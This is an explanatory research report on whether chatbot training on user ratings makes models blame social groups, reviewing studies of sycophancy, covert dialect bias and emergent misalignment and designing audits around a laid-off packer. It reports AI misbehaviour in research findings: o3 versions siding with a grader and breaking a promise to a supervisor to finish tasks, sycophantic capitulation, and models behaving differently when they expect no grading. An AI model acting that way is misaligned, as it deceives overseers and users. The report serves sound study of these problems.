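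The pizza results show that every system adapted when the stakes were low, but not whether preference tuning caused this. Restraint on politics could likewise come from ratings, from written rules or from filters that developers added later. Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 3, which had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change.

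Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that finding the source would require testing the same model at successive stages of training, or comparing a tuned model with its untuned version.

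## Whether the model's default explanation changes

Several teams have compared the same model before and after a stage of training. Their results matter for users other than the packer, because if training changes the default explanation, people who ask a neutral question will get the changed one too.

The model's default explanation could change because most raters share a prejudice, because the model can't distinguish users who want a prejudiced answer from those who don't, or because training on one subject affects answers on others. No study appears to have directly tested any of these possibilities with explanations that blame a group. The closest experiments concern political opinions, economics and a tendency to mention goblins.

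### When most raters agree

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that blames immigrants for unemployment, 40 percent prefer one that blames employers, and the model starts by giving each answer half the time. The reward gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. After training at optimization strength 1, the model would blame immigrants 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. At strength 5, it would do so 88 percent of the time.

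Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found this kind of amplification in practice. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent, and trained three small open models on them. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models' answers were more lopsided than the training data. On other questions, the answers shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift leveled off once one group supplied about 70 percent of the examples.

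The amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. It was also weaker when training ended with reinforcement learning than when it ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common preference-tuning method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

DPO was also poor at undoing an existing slant. When a model leaned toward one party, DPO on balanced data changed it little, and a strongly slanted model needed data in which the opposing party's answers clearly outnumbered the others. Training directly on balanced example answers worked much better. So if ratings had pushed a chatbot toward blaming a group, a fairer sample of raters might not be enough to reverse that.

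These were survey opinions, and holding the majority view of either party isn't a prejudice. The model's default explanation would shift to blaming an ethnic minority only if most raters rewarded such answers, which seems unlikely given how PRISM's annotators reacted to inflammatory language. Raters seem more likely to reward answers that blame groups they feel free to dislike, such as politicians or the rich.

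### When a reward affects other users

When the model can't tell users apart, feedback from the majority usually outweighs feedback from a minority who reward scapegoating. But a reward meant for one kind of conversation can still affect how the model responds in other kinds.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI rewarded its models during training for playing it well. The reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other answers did.

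OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The company thinks this happened partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples in later training. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

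If a company rewarded scapegoating answers to the few users who liked them, such answers might likewise become slightly more common for everyone. However, many users would penalize a scapegoating answer, as would most safety training, whereas few people object to a mention of goblins. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to exploit 2 percent of its users, its scores on general tests hardly changed. Mentions of goblins also stayed heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers, so even in that case the default changed much less than the answers that earned the reward.

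### From economics to race

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied whether a slant on one subject spreads to others. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were dry and defensible, never mentioned parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model a little further) on each set of answers.

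A language model then scored the copies' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine and the environment, from 0 to 1. In the table, positive numbers are shifts to the left and negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Training data | Model | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | GPT-4.1 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | GPT-4.1 | −0.19 |
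| Left-leaning business advice | GPT-4.1 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | GPT-4.1 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice stressing structural causes | GPT-4.1 | +0.15 |
| Left-leaning economics | Gemma 3 12B | +0.09 |
| Right-leaning economics | Gemma 3 12B | −0.04 |

The 50 workplace advice answers attributed individual employees' problems to systems and structures. Training on them moved the model's answers on other subjects almost as far left as training on 200 answers on left-leaning economics did.

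Some of the models also gave new explanations for differences between groups. When the researchers asked the model trained on right-leaning economics what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. The question gave no hint of the user's views, so this is a change in a default explanation. How much discrimination contributes is contested, so the answer isn't clearly prejudiced, but it treats the question as settled. A copy trained on the same material in a chattier tone went further and attributed 70 to 80 percent of the gap in IQ scores between Black and White people to genes, a claim the evidence doesn't support.

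The model trained on left-leaning economics also produced extreme answers. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. That answer endorses violence but, unlike the claim about IQ, doesn't blame a particular group. The study didn't count how often either model blamed a group.

The researchers picked these examples because they were striking. They also scored how extreme the model's answers were on 85 prompts that invited hard-right views and 85 that invited hard-left ones. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score on the hard-right prompts from 0.09 to 0.28, and training on left-leaning economics raised the score on the hard-left prompts from 0.11 to 0.37. But the right-trained model also scored 0.31 on the hard-left prompts. A shift to the right can't easily explain that, so the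 training may also have made the model more likely to go along with a leading question.

In another experiment with a similar result, the researchers trained a copy of the model on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. The change of tone alone made the model more agreeable about false beliefs. When users expressed dangerous delusions, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

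The spread had limits. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Gemma, a smaller model, shifted much less than GPT-4.1. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift, while the right-trained model still differed significantly from the original on only 2 of 10 subjects. On an independent set of survey questions, a partisan score that started at +0.05 moved only to +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training. The spread would probably be weaker in a commercial chatbot, because political material is a small part of what it learns from. The study trained the models on example answers, so it doesn't show that ratings would have the same effect.

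### Traits that spread through ratings

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12 percent before preference tuning to 32 percent after it, yet the researchers found no examples of this behavior in the preference data. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in to a false correction in any of them.

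The cause was mostly which models had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs with the labels reversed, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, OLMo gave in only 0.6 percent of the time. It seems to have learned from slight differences spread across the whole dataset, which would explain why removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

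If a company preferred answers from a model more inclined to blame some group, the new model might pick up that habit even from answers about cooking and spreadsheets. This is speculation, since the study measured only whether models gave in on factual questions. The effect also depends on how developers build the data. Sycophancy fell slightly with the original preference data for Tülu 3, which drew on a wider pool of models.

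### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give violent and deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. If training on insecure code can do this, it seems possible that rewarding flattery could lead to prejudice.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. It compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences from eight categories, including bias and discrimination. GPT-4o became worse on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception. But only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs.

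The harm usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven open-model runs where it occurred, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. It is less encouraging that the affected models were large, as commercial chatbots often are.

Other experiments found that misalignment spread more readily. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, even though some had been pretrained on data designed to make them better behaved. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) is more relevant to prejudice. After researchers trained models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting but would be wrong in another, the share of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4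 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model.

The most direct test of whether training a model to flatter people causes broader misalignment is *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which found that training on sycophantic answers raised measures of such misalignment only slightly, by less than 5 percentage points. Those measures covered truthfulness, deception and compliance with harmful requests, so they could have missed a new tendency to blame groups. Still, a model can evidently learn to flatter people without becoming worse in every other way.

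### Social bias before and after tuning

If preference tuning often made default explanations more prejudiced, models should show more social bias after it than before. Most comparisons don't find this.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. It measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people, than to its opposite, which calls Italy full of diligent people. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7 percent of pretraining. The bias then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and the later stages of fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some types of bias.

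The researchers also found that the models favored stereotypes more strongly when the words in them appeared together more often in the pretraining text. A default tendency to link a group with laziness may therefore come mostly from that text, and ratings may do little to create or remove it. But a model can assign a sentence a high probability without offering it as an explanation. OLMo 2's developers also didn't tune it on the reactions of its own users, so the study can't show the effect of such training.

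*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT models' answers to identical requests from users with typically male and typically female names. Across 19 tasks, including career advice and performance reviews, harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth as common after reinforcement learning as before it. Other safeguards that OpenAI added late in training may have contributed. The final models are now old, but the result shows that this stage of training can reduce prejudice when developers work at it.

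The packer's age might matter more than her sex. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports a test of how OLMo judged job applicants after each stage of training. Age bias grew significantly worse when the model learned from example answers, and hardly changed during preference tuning or the final reinforcement learning. The result covers only one model and one task, but it again suggests that ratings aren't the main source of the bias.

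### Overt and covert prejudice

These averages could hide a change in the form of prejudice. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in Standard American English, then looked at which traits the models associated with the speakers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect hinted at the speaker's race. This covert prejudice seemed strongest in models trained on human feedback.

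Hofmann and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues isolated it in *Aligning to What?* (2025) by tuning Llama 3 8B with three methods. Covert prejudice kept the same overall pattern after all three, while overt prejudice changed more easily. Tuning for longer or on different preference data didn't change the covert pattern much either.

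Llama 3 associated African American English with both very favorable and very unfavorable traits, but with one set of texts it consistently linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result, that Llama 3 70B showed more covert bias after Meta's alignment training than before it. In the explicit test, the model had to say whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative things. In the implicit test, it had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

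| Test | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to interpret "black" and "white" as colors. They argue that its safety training had no effect because the model didn't detect that race was involved. When they adjusted a smaller aligned model's internal activity to make it treat the words as races, biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

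But if the model interpreted the words as colors, some of its answers may not have been about race. Many revolvers are black, and many English phrases use "black" for bad things. When the researchers replaced the two colors with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5 percent of the time, which is below chance. The study shows that alignment can fail when a prompt is ambiguous, but the rise to 91.4 percent probably overstates how much racial prejudice grew.

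Tuning can also leave overt prejudice in place while reducing some covert prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that bias got worse when the prompt named the dialect, and that this overt bias remained pronounced after safety training. Further training for fairness reduced covert bias for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement was less consistent when it compared two tweets.

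Covert prejudice could affect explanations even if a chatbot never insults anyone. A model might refuse to say that immigrants are lazy, yet choose "too little effort" more often when explaining why a worker received a warning if that worker's English is imperfect. User feedback is unlikely to correct this, because a user who sees one answer can't tell how it would have differed for another worker. Reward models may even make the prejudice worse, since earlier research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* found that they often gave lower scores to texts in African American English.

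### What written rules ask for

AI companies set their own rules on fairness as well as relying on raters. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery and automatic agreement. It allows a model to sympathize with a user's reasons for holding a view, but the facts the model gives shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The model should also apply consistent standards to different people and not discriminate by protected traits.

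The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rules out sycophancy and calls for even-handed treatment of political subjects. Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and present several perspectives where people reasonably disagree, but state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear.

Both documents would rule out changing the cause of the packer's dismissal to suit a user's politics. They give less guidance on how much weight to give an explanation that is partly true. Rules about protected traits don't usually cover the rich, landlords or people without degrees, so those groups depend on the broader requirements of fairness and accuracy.

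There is little evidence on how well it works to train models to follow such rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a reward based on an AI's reading of Anthropic's principles still favored flattery. The fall in gender stereotypes in OpenAI's models is more encouraging, though that study didn't test whether written rules caused it.

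A rule affects training only if something scores the answers by it, and the scorer may apply some rules better than others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether five reward models preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one. Four of the models were less accurate on discrimination than on any of the other four categories, choosing the safe answer 76 to 86 percent of the time. The same models chose the safe answer at least 90 percent of the time when the risk was dangerous information.

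### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to aim for whatever it believes will earn a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions were saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to help users usually behaves like one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, because the grader normally rewards helping users. To tell the two goals apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos, from which it learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the model's only goal were to help users, each copy would adopt the style it had learned that users preferred.

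Instead, the copies often sided with the grader, and copies made from later versions of o3 did so more. The pattern was the same when the researchers set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. When they set users against the leadership, without a grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

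The researchers then tested a moral choice. They taught some copies of the model that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught others the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

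These experiments involved computer code, and o3 had not yet had the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's behavior may vary between settings. In ordinary chat, for example, it might rely on a sense of what satisfies users. But if the tendency carries over to social questions, its effect depends on who the grader is.

When users grade a model's answers, training rewards the model for pleasing them. A model trained on the packer's thumbs-up would be rewarded for telling her what she wants to hear, so it might blame immigrants if she seemed to, which would be conditional agreement. If a question revealed nothing about the user's views, the model would have to guess what a typical user would reward, and its default explanation would depend on that guess.

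The same tendency could protect the packer when someone else grades the answers, such as a paid annotator or an AI applying written rules. If the model predicted a penalty for scapegoating, it would avoid scapegoating even if the packer wanted it. But it could still express prejudices that the grader tended to miss. And a model that avoided prejudice only because prejudice lowered its predicted score might express it in conversations that it predicted would not be graded.

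### Giving other people a veto

One way to change what the grader rewards is to include the judgments of people other than the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated people. When a user asks for advice about a conflict, a language model lists the people the advice could affect and keeps the few most relevant. The model in training then writes several answers, including some from those people's points of view. A simulation of each person, and one of the user, accepts or vetoes each answer. Preference tuning then favors answers that everyone accepts over answers that anyone vetoes.

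The researchers tested the method on four small open models, using the same kinds of questions as Cheng and colleagues' earlier studies.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of a plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a poster whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both parties to the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Difference from human approval rates on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

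These are large improvements, and the method needs no human ratings or stronger model to learn from. But one language model simulates all the people, so they may all miss objections that a panel of real people with different backgrounds might raise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a related proposal by Stray and others, under which a good answer to a contested political question is one that people on opposing sides approve of. Stray and others checked this standard with a large group of human raters.

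The method hasn't been tested on explanations that blame a social group, and it would need some changes to handle them. The packer's question affects millions of immigrants, but a model choosing the few most relevant people might pick her husband, her former manager and a colleague. The panel would also have to include rich people when a user blamed the rich. A veto can also block a true answer. If the packer had good evidence that her manager dismissed her because of her age, the simulated manager might well veto an answer that said so.

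## How the effect could be detected

To find out whether user feedback makes a chatbot blame social groups, a company could examine the ratings, the reward model, the chatbot before and after tuning, and conversations with real users. Examining only one of these wouldn't be enough, because users might reward scapegoating without changing the chatbot if a safety reward outweighs their ratings. The chatbot might also start blaming immigrants because of its example data, even though no user rewarded it.

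### Whether blaming answers win

The answers in existing pairs seldom differ in whom they blame, so researchers would have to write new answers. For example, the packer might say that her warehouse lost its biggest customer and bought a sorting machine. One answer could attribute her dismissal to the loss of that customer, another to immigrants who undercut everyone, and a third to rich owners who enjoy ruining people. A fourth could console her without naming a cause. All four should be equally long, warm and confident, because raters might otherwise choose a scapegoating answer for its bluntness.

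People would then choose between pairs of these answers, and the researchers would calculate Shapira and colleagues' mixed-pair bias statistic. About 780 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a 55 percent win rate for scapegoating from an even split. The researchers should calculate the statistic separately for raters who wrote the question and raters who didn't, which would test the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. They should also separate raters who already blame the group from the rest, because such raters may be too few to affect the average.

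Thumbs-up data is harder to audit because users rate so few answers. If users gave thumbs-ups at the rate Meta's users gave hearts, 10,000 scapegoating answers would receive only about ten. To collect more ratings, a company could pay volunteers to describe a real setback and rate several answers to it. People who know they are in a study may be less likely to approve of prejudice, but the company shouldn't send prejudiced answers to unsuspecting users to collect ratings.

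### Scoring the same answer after different prompts

Auditing a reward model is cheaper because it doesn't require raters. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers had a model write 16 answers to each prompt, then scored each answer after the original prompt and again after a copy that changed only the race or gender mentioned. They kept only answers that fit both prompts without rewording, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

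The reward model, a recent one from Skywork, scored answers higher when they followed the white version of a prompt. The advantage was 0.331 points for answers the language model had written for the white version and 0.153 points for answers it had written for the black version. A common type of reinforcement learning compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so the advantage shared by both groups doesn't affect it. But the difference between the two figures does affect it, because it means that, apart from the shared advantage, answers score slightly higher after the version they were written for. Training on these scores would therefore reward a chatbot for tailoring its answers to race.

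The same method would work for the packer's question if the prompts differed in her opinion instead of her race. Here are some invented scores:

| Prompt | Answer names the lost customer | Answer blames immigrants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only why she lost her job | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Accuses immigrants | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

This reward model prefers the accurate answer in both cases, so an audit that checked only which answer scored higher would miss the problem. But the accusation raises the reward for blaming immigrants by 1.8 points relative to the accurate answer. Suppose the chatbot initially blames immigrants 10 percent of the time after either prompt and otherwise gives the accurate answer. Training at optimization strength 1 would reduce that rate to 1.5 percent for the neutral question but only to 8.3 percent for the accusation. The chatbot would blame immigrants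 less often than before with both users, but more than five times as often with the user who made the accusation as with the one who asked the neutral question. An audit should therefore report the gap between users as well as the change for each.

Elle developed a method that is more relevant to the default explanation. She converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers to survey questions into a distribution of opinions, then compared it with the answers of different demographic groups. The reward models resembled some groups more than others, and the ranking of groups was similar across models. A developer could use this method to find out whose views a reward model favors when the user has expressed none. A reward model can match a group's survey answers without matching its prejudices, so the developer would still need to score answers that assign blame.

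### A test built around the packer

A company that wants to know whether thumbs-up data has made its chatbot more likely to blame groups could write requests about a lost job, a burglary, unaffordable rent and a failed exam. Each request should contain enough facts to support some causes much better than others. The request about the packer's lost job, for example, would mention the lost customer and the sorting machine.

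The company would write 14 versions of each request, all with the same facts. A neutral version asks only why it happened. An angry version adds that the user is furious but accuses nobody. It is included because a chatbot might blame groups more whenever a user is upset, which could be mistaken for agreement with the user's views. The other 12 versions each accuse or defend one of six groups: immigrants, rich people, women, men, young people and pensioners. For example, the packer could write that immigrants have ruined her town, or that her neighbors blame immigrants and she finds this unfair.

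Four outcomes would give 56 versions. If the company worded each version in 50 ways and collected one answer to each wording, it would have 2,800 answers from each model tested.

The test should also include some requests with evidence that a group's arrival did matter, such as the packer's statement that workers on temporary visas replaced her whole shift. A good answer to these requests would be different. Without them, a chatbot could pass by never mentioning immigrants.

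The chatbot should write freely instead of choosing a culprit from a list, because a forced choice can produce misleading results. *Beyond the Name* (2026) asked nine models to compare job applicants whose résumés hinted at different ethnic backgrounds. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so in at least 94 percent of pairs. When they had to choose, they mostly picked whichever applicant came first, and some groups appeared to be selected only 39 percent as often as the comparison group. That disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. A chatbot that must choose between blaming immigrants and blaming the rich might likewise appear to have a prejudice that it would never express unprompted.

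The test also shouldn't present the groups side by side. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for money. When the claimants differed only in race or gender, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When their circumstances differed too, which disguised the comparison, equal splits became much rarer and the gaps between groups, though still fairly small, were three to four times as large. The company should therefore ask about each group in a separate conversation and randomly vary incidental details, such as the town and the type of warehouse.

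Judges would then record which causes an answer names, how much weight it gives each one, and whether it attributes a motive or trait to a group. Raj and colleagues' attribution score wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't take groups into account. The judges would count disputed cases separately from prejudiced ones.

### Isolating the effect of user feedback

The company would give the test to three versions of the chatbot. One is the checkpoint saved just before preference tuning. The other two are tuned from that checkpoint, one with user feedback and the other, the control, without it. Both should be tuned with the same prompts, the same number of training steps and the same rewards for safety and helpfulness.

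Without a control, the company would know that tuning had changed the chatbot but not which part of tuning was responsible. For example, Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before, but that comparison covers everything the model learned in between. Meta's researchers had a suitable control in their trial of heart reactions, but they didn't measure blame.

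Leaving out one reward makes the others relatively stronger, which could itself change the chatbot. To check for this, the company could train another version on shuffled feedback, in which the same mix of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is attached to answers at random. It should also repeat each training run, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

The results can then be summarized with three measures. The default shift for a group is the share of answers to the neutral question that unfairly blame it in the version trained on user feedback, minus the same share in the control. The sympathetic-user shift is the same difference when the user accuses the group. The group asymmetry is the difference between two groups' shifts. Here is an invented set of results:

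| Share of answers that unfairly blame the group | Before tuning | Control | With user feedback | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, neutral question | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Immigrants, user accuses them | 2% | 5% | 22% | 17 points |
| The rich, user accuses them | 4% | 7% | 15% | 8 points |

In this example, user feedback has taught the chatbot to agree with users who accuse a group, but it hasn't changed the default explanation. The effect is 9 points larger for immigrants than for the rich. Someone who only compared the chatbot before and after tuning would have attributed a 20-point rise in answers that blame immigrants to user feedback, although 3 of those points also appeared in the control.

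The versions in which users defend a group help interpret such a result. If the chatbot also started blaming immigrants more when the packer defended them, it would be disagreeing with her, and it might have learned to blame immigrants whenever somebody mentions them.

The asymmetry also needs care because the owners did decide to buy the sorting machine. Answers that blame the rich are therefore more likely to be partly right, and judges may disagree more about them. Comparing changes between versions of the chatbot instead of levels removes much of this problem, because the facts are the same for every version, but not all of it, since training might make defensible criticisms more common without affecting unfair ones.

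### Why averages mislead

Suppose that 2 percent of users accuse a group, and that tuning raises the share of prejudiced answers they receive from 2 to 22 percent. Everyone else's share stays at 2 percent. The overall rate after tuning is then

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 22% = 2.4%

An elevenfold increase for the affected users has raised the average by 0.4 points. A standard formula gives the number of answers, n, that the company needs from each version of the chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the 5 percent significance level:

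n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level.

| Whose answers the company compares | Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2% | 2.4% | About 21,100 |
| Affected users only | 2% | 22% | About 38 |
| A group of users, half of whom are affected | 2% | 12% | About 98 |

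The formula is only approximate when the numbers are this small, and a stricter test would need about 50 answers from affected users instead of 38. That is still about 400 times fewer than the company would need if it averaged over everyone. The last row shows that even a rough guess about who the affected users are makes the search much easier. A larger sample doesn't help, though, if it includes none of them, which is why standard tests missed the chatbot that exploited 2 percent of its simulated users.

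By this formula, the 50 wordings of each version should be enough to detect a rise as large as the one for the affected users. Combining the four outcomes gives 200 answers to users who accuse a given group, enough to usually detect a rise from 2 to about 8 percent. Testing the default explanation requires a larger sample, because even a small shift would affect everyone who asks. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent would take about 3,800 neutral answers from each version, so the company should write many more neutral requests than the basic design includes.

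The company should also decide beforehand which comparisons matter most. The accusing versions alone have 24 combinations of group and outcome. If the company tested each at the 5 percent level, it could expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

### Replaying real conversations

Invented requests may not resemble what people write to a chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated a way for OpenAI to test an unreleased model on real messages. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. Other models then checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

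The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and compared their forecasts with what happened after four releases of GPT-5 models. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused problems before.

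The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on the main measure than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they did better for behaviors that changed a lot. In the worst case, the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, such as in tool behavior.

To look for prejudiced explanations with this method, a company could select conversations in which a user blames a group for some misfortune, then have the control and the version trained on user feedback each write the next answer. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were of this kind, 1.3 million conversations would contain about 130. That is enough to detect a large effect overall, but if the conversations involved six groups, each group would have only about 22.

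Replays also miss some relevant users and effects. OpenAI's sample excluded temporary chats and people who hadn't allowed the company to use their data. The new model wrote only one answer in each conversation, so the method can't show whether a chatbot would gradually give in as the packer kept complaining. This could matter because Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9 percent of other conversations.

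Outside researchers usually can't see a company's conversations or checkpoints. But they can replay conversations from public collections such as WildChat, from which the OpenAI team got weaker but still informative forecasts. They could show that a released chatbot agrees with users who blame a group, though without a control they couldn't show that user feedback was the cause.

### What existing tests cover

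Several existing tests cover part of what the company would need. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the one closest to the packer's case. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question about the border contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and another contains the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, including amplifying the user's stance, covering a subject one-sidedly and presenting political opinions as the model's own.

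The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than the company's earlier models. The test can detect some conditional agreement because its questions vary the user's apparent politics, but its scores don't separate prejudice from other kinds of one-sidedness.

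OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. This is reassuring about the average answer, but most people aren't asking about politics. Suppose 1 answer in 5,000 goes to someone who blames a group for a misfortune. If half of those answers endorsed the accusation, the endorsements would make up only 0.01 percent of all answers. The rate of biased answers to users like the packer would be much more informative.

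Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of how a model handles 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on the same topic, such as arguments for Republican and Democratic health care policies. A model does well if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

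Pairs of requests are a good way to look for asymmetry, and Anthropic has published its test, so anyone can use it. But a chatbot that is equally prejudiced in both directions could still score as even-handed. For example, it could get a perfect score by writing one persuasive essay that blames immigrants for poverty and an equally persuasive one that blames the rich. Anthropic separately measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views, which would catch some of these cases. The test is also limited to single replies and mostly covers American politics.

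The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests for prejudice more directly. Its questions ask which of two people from different groups did something, and in the ambiguous ones the right answer is that nobody can tell. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) explains how the scoring works. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 8 of its 10 mistakes fit a stereotype while the other 2 go against it. The mistakes lean toward the stereotype by (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the error rate of 0.1 gives 0.06, which BBQ reports as 6 on a scale from −100 to 100.

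That study also ran every question with the answer options in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for prejudice. It included both tuned and untuned models, a comparison needed to detect the effects of tuning. But BBQ's standard questions don't come from a user who has already accused somebody, so a chatbot could score 0 and still agree with the packer about immigrants.

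Persona vectors, a method Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, could help a company find the training data responsible for the effect. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity when they told it to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and when they told it not to. The average difference between the two is a direction that represents the trait. Training on answers that lie further in that direction than the model's own answers tends to strengthen the trait, so developers can flag such answers before training.

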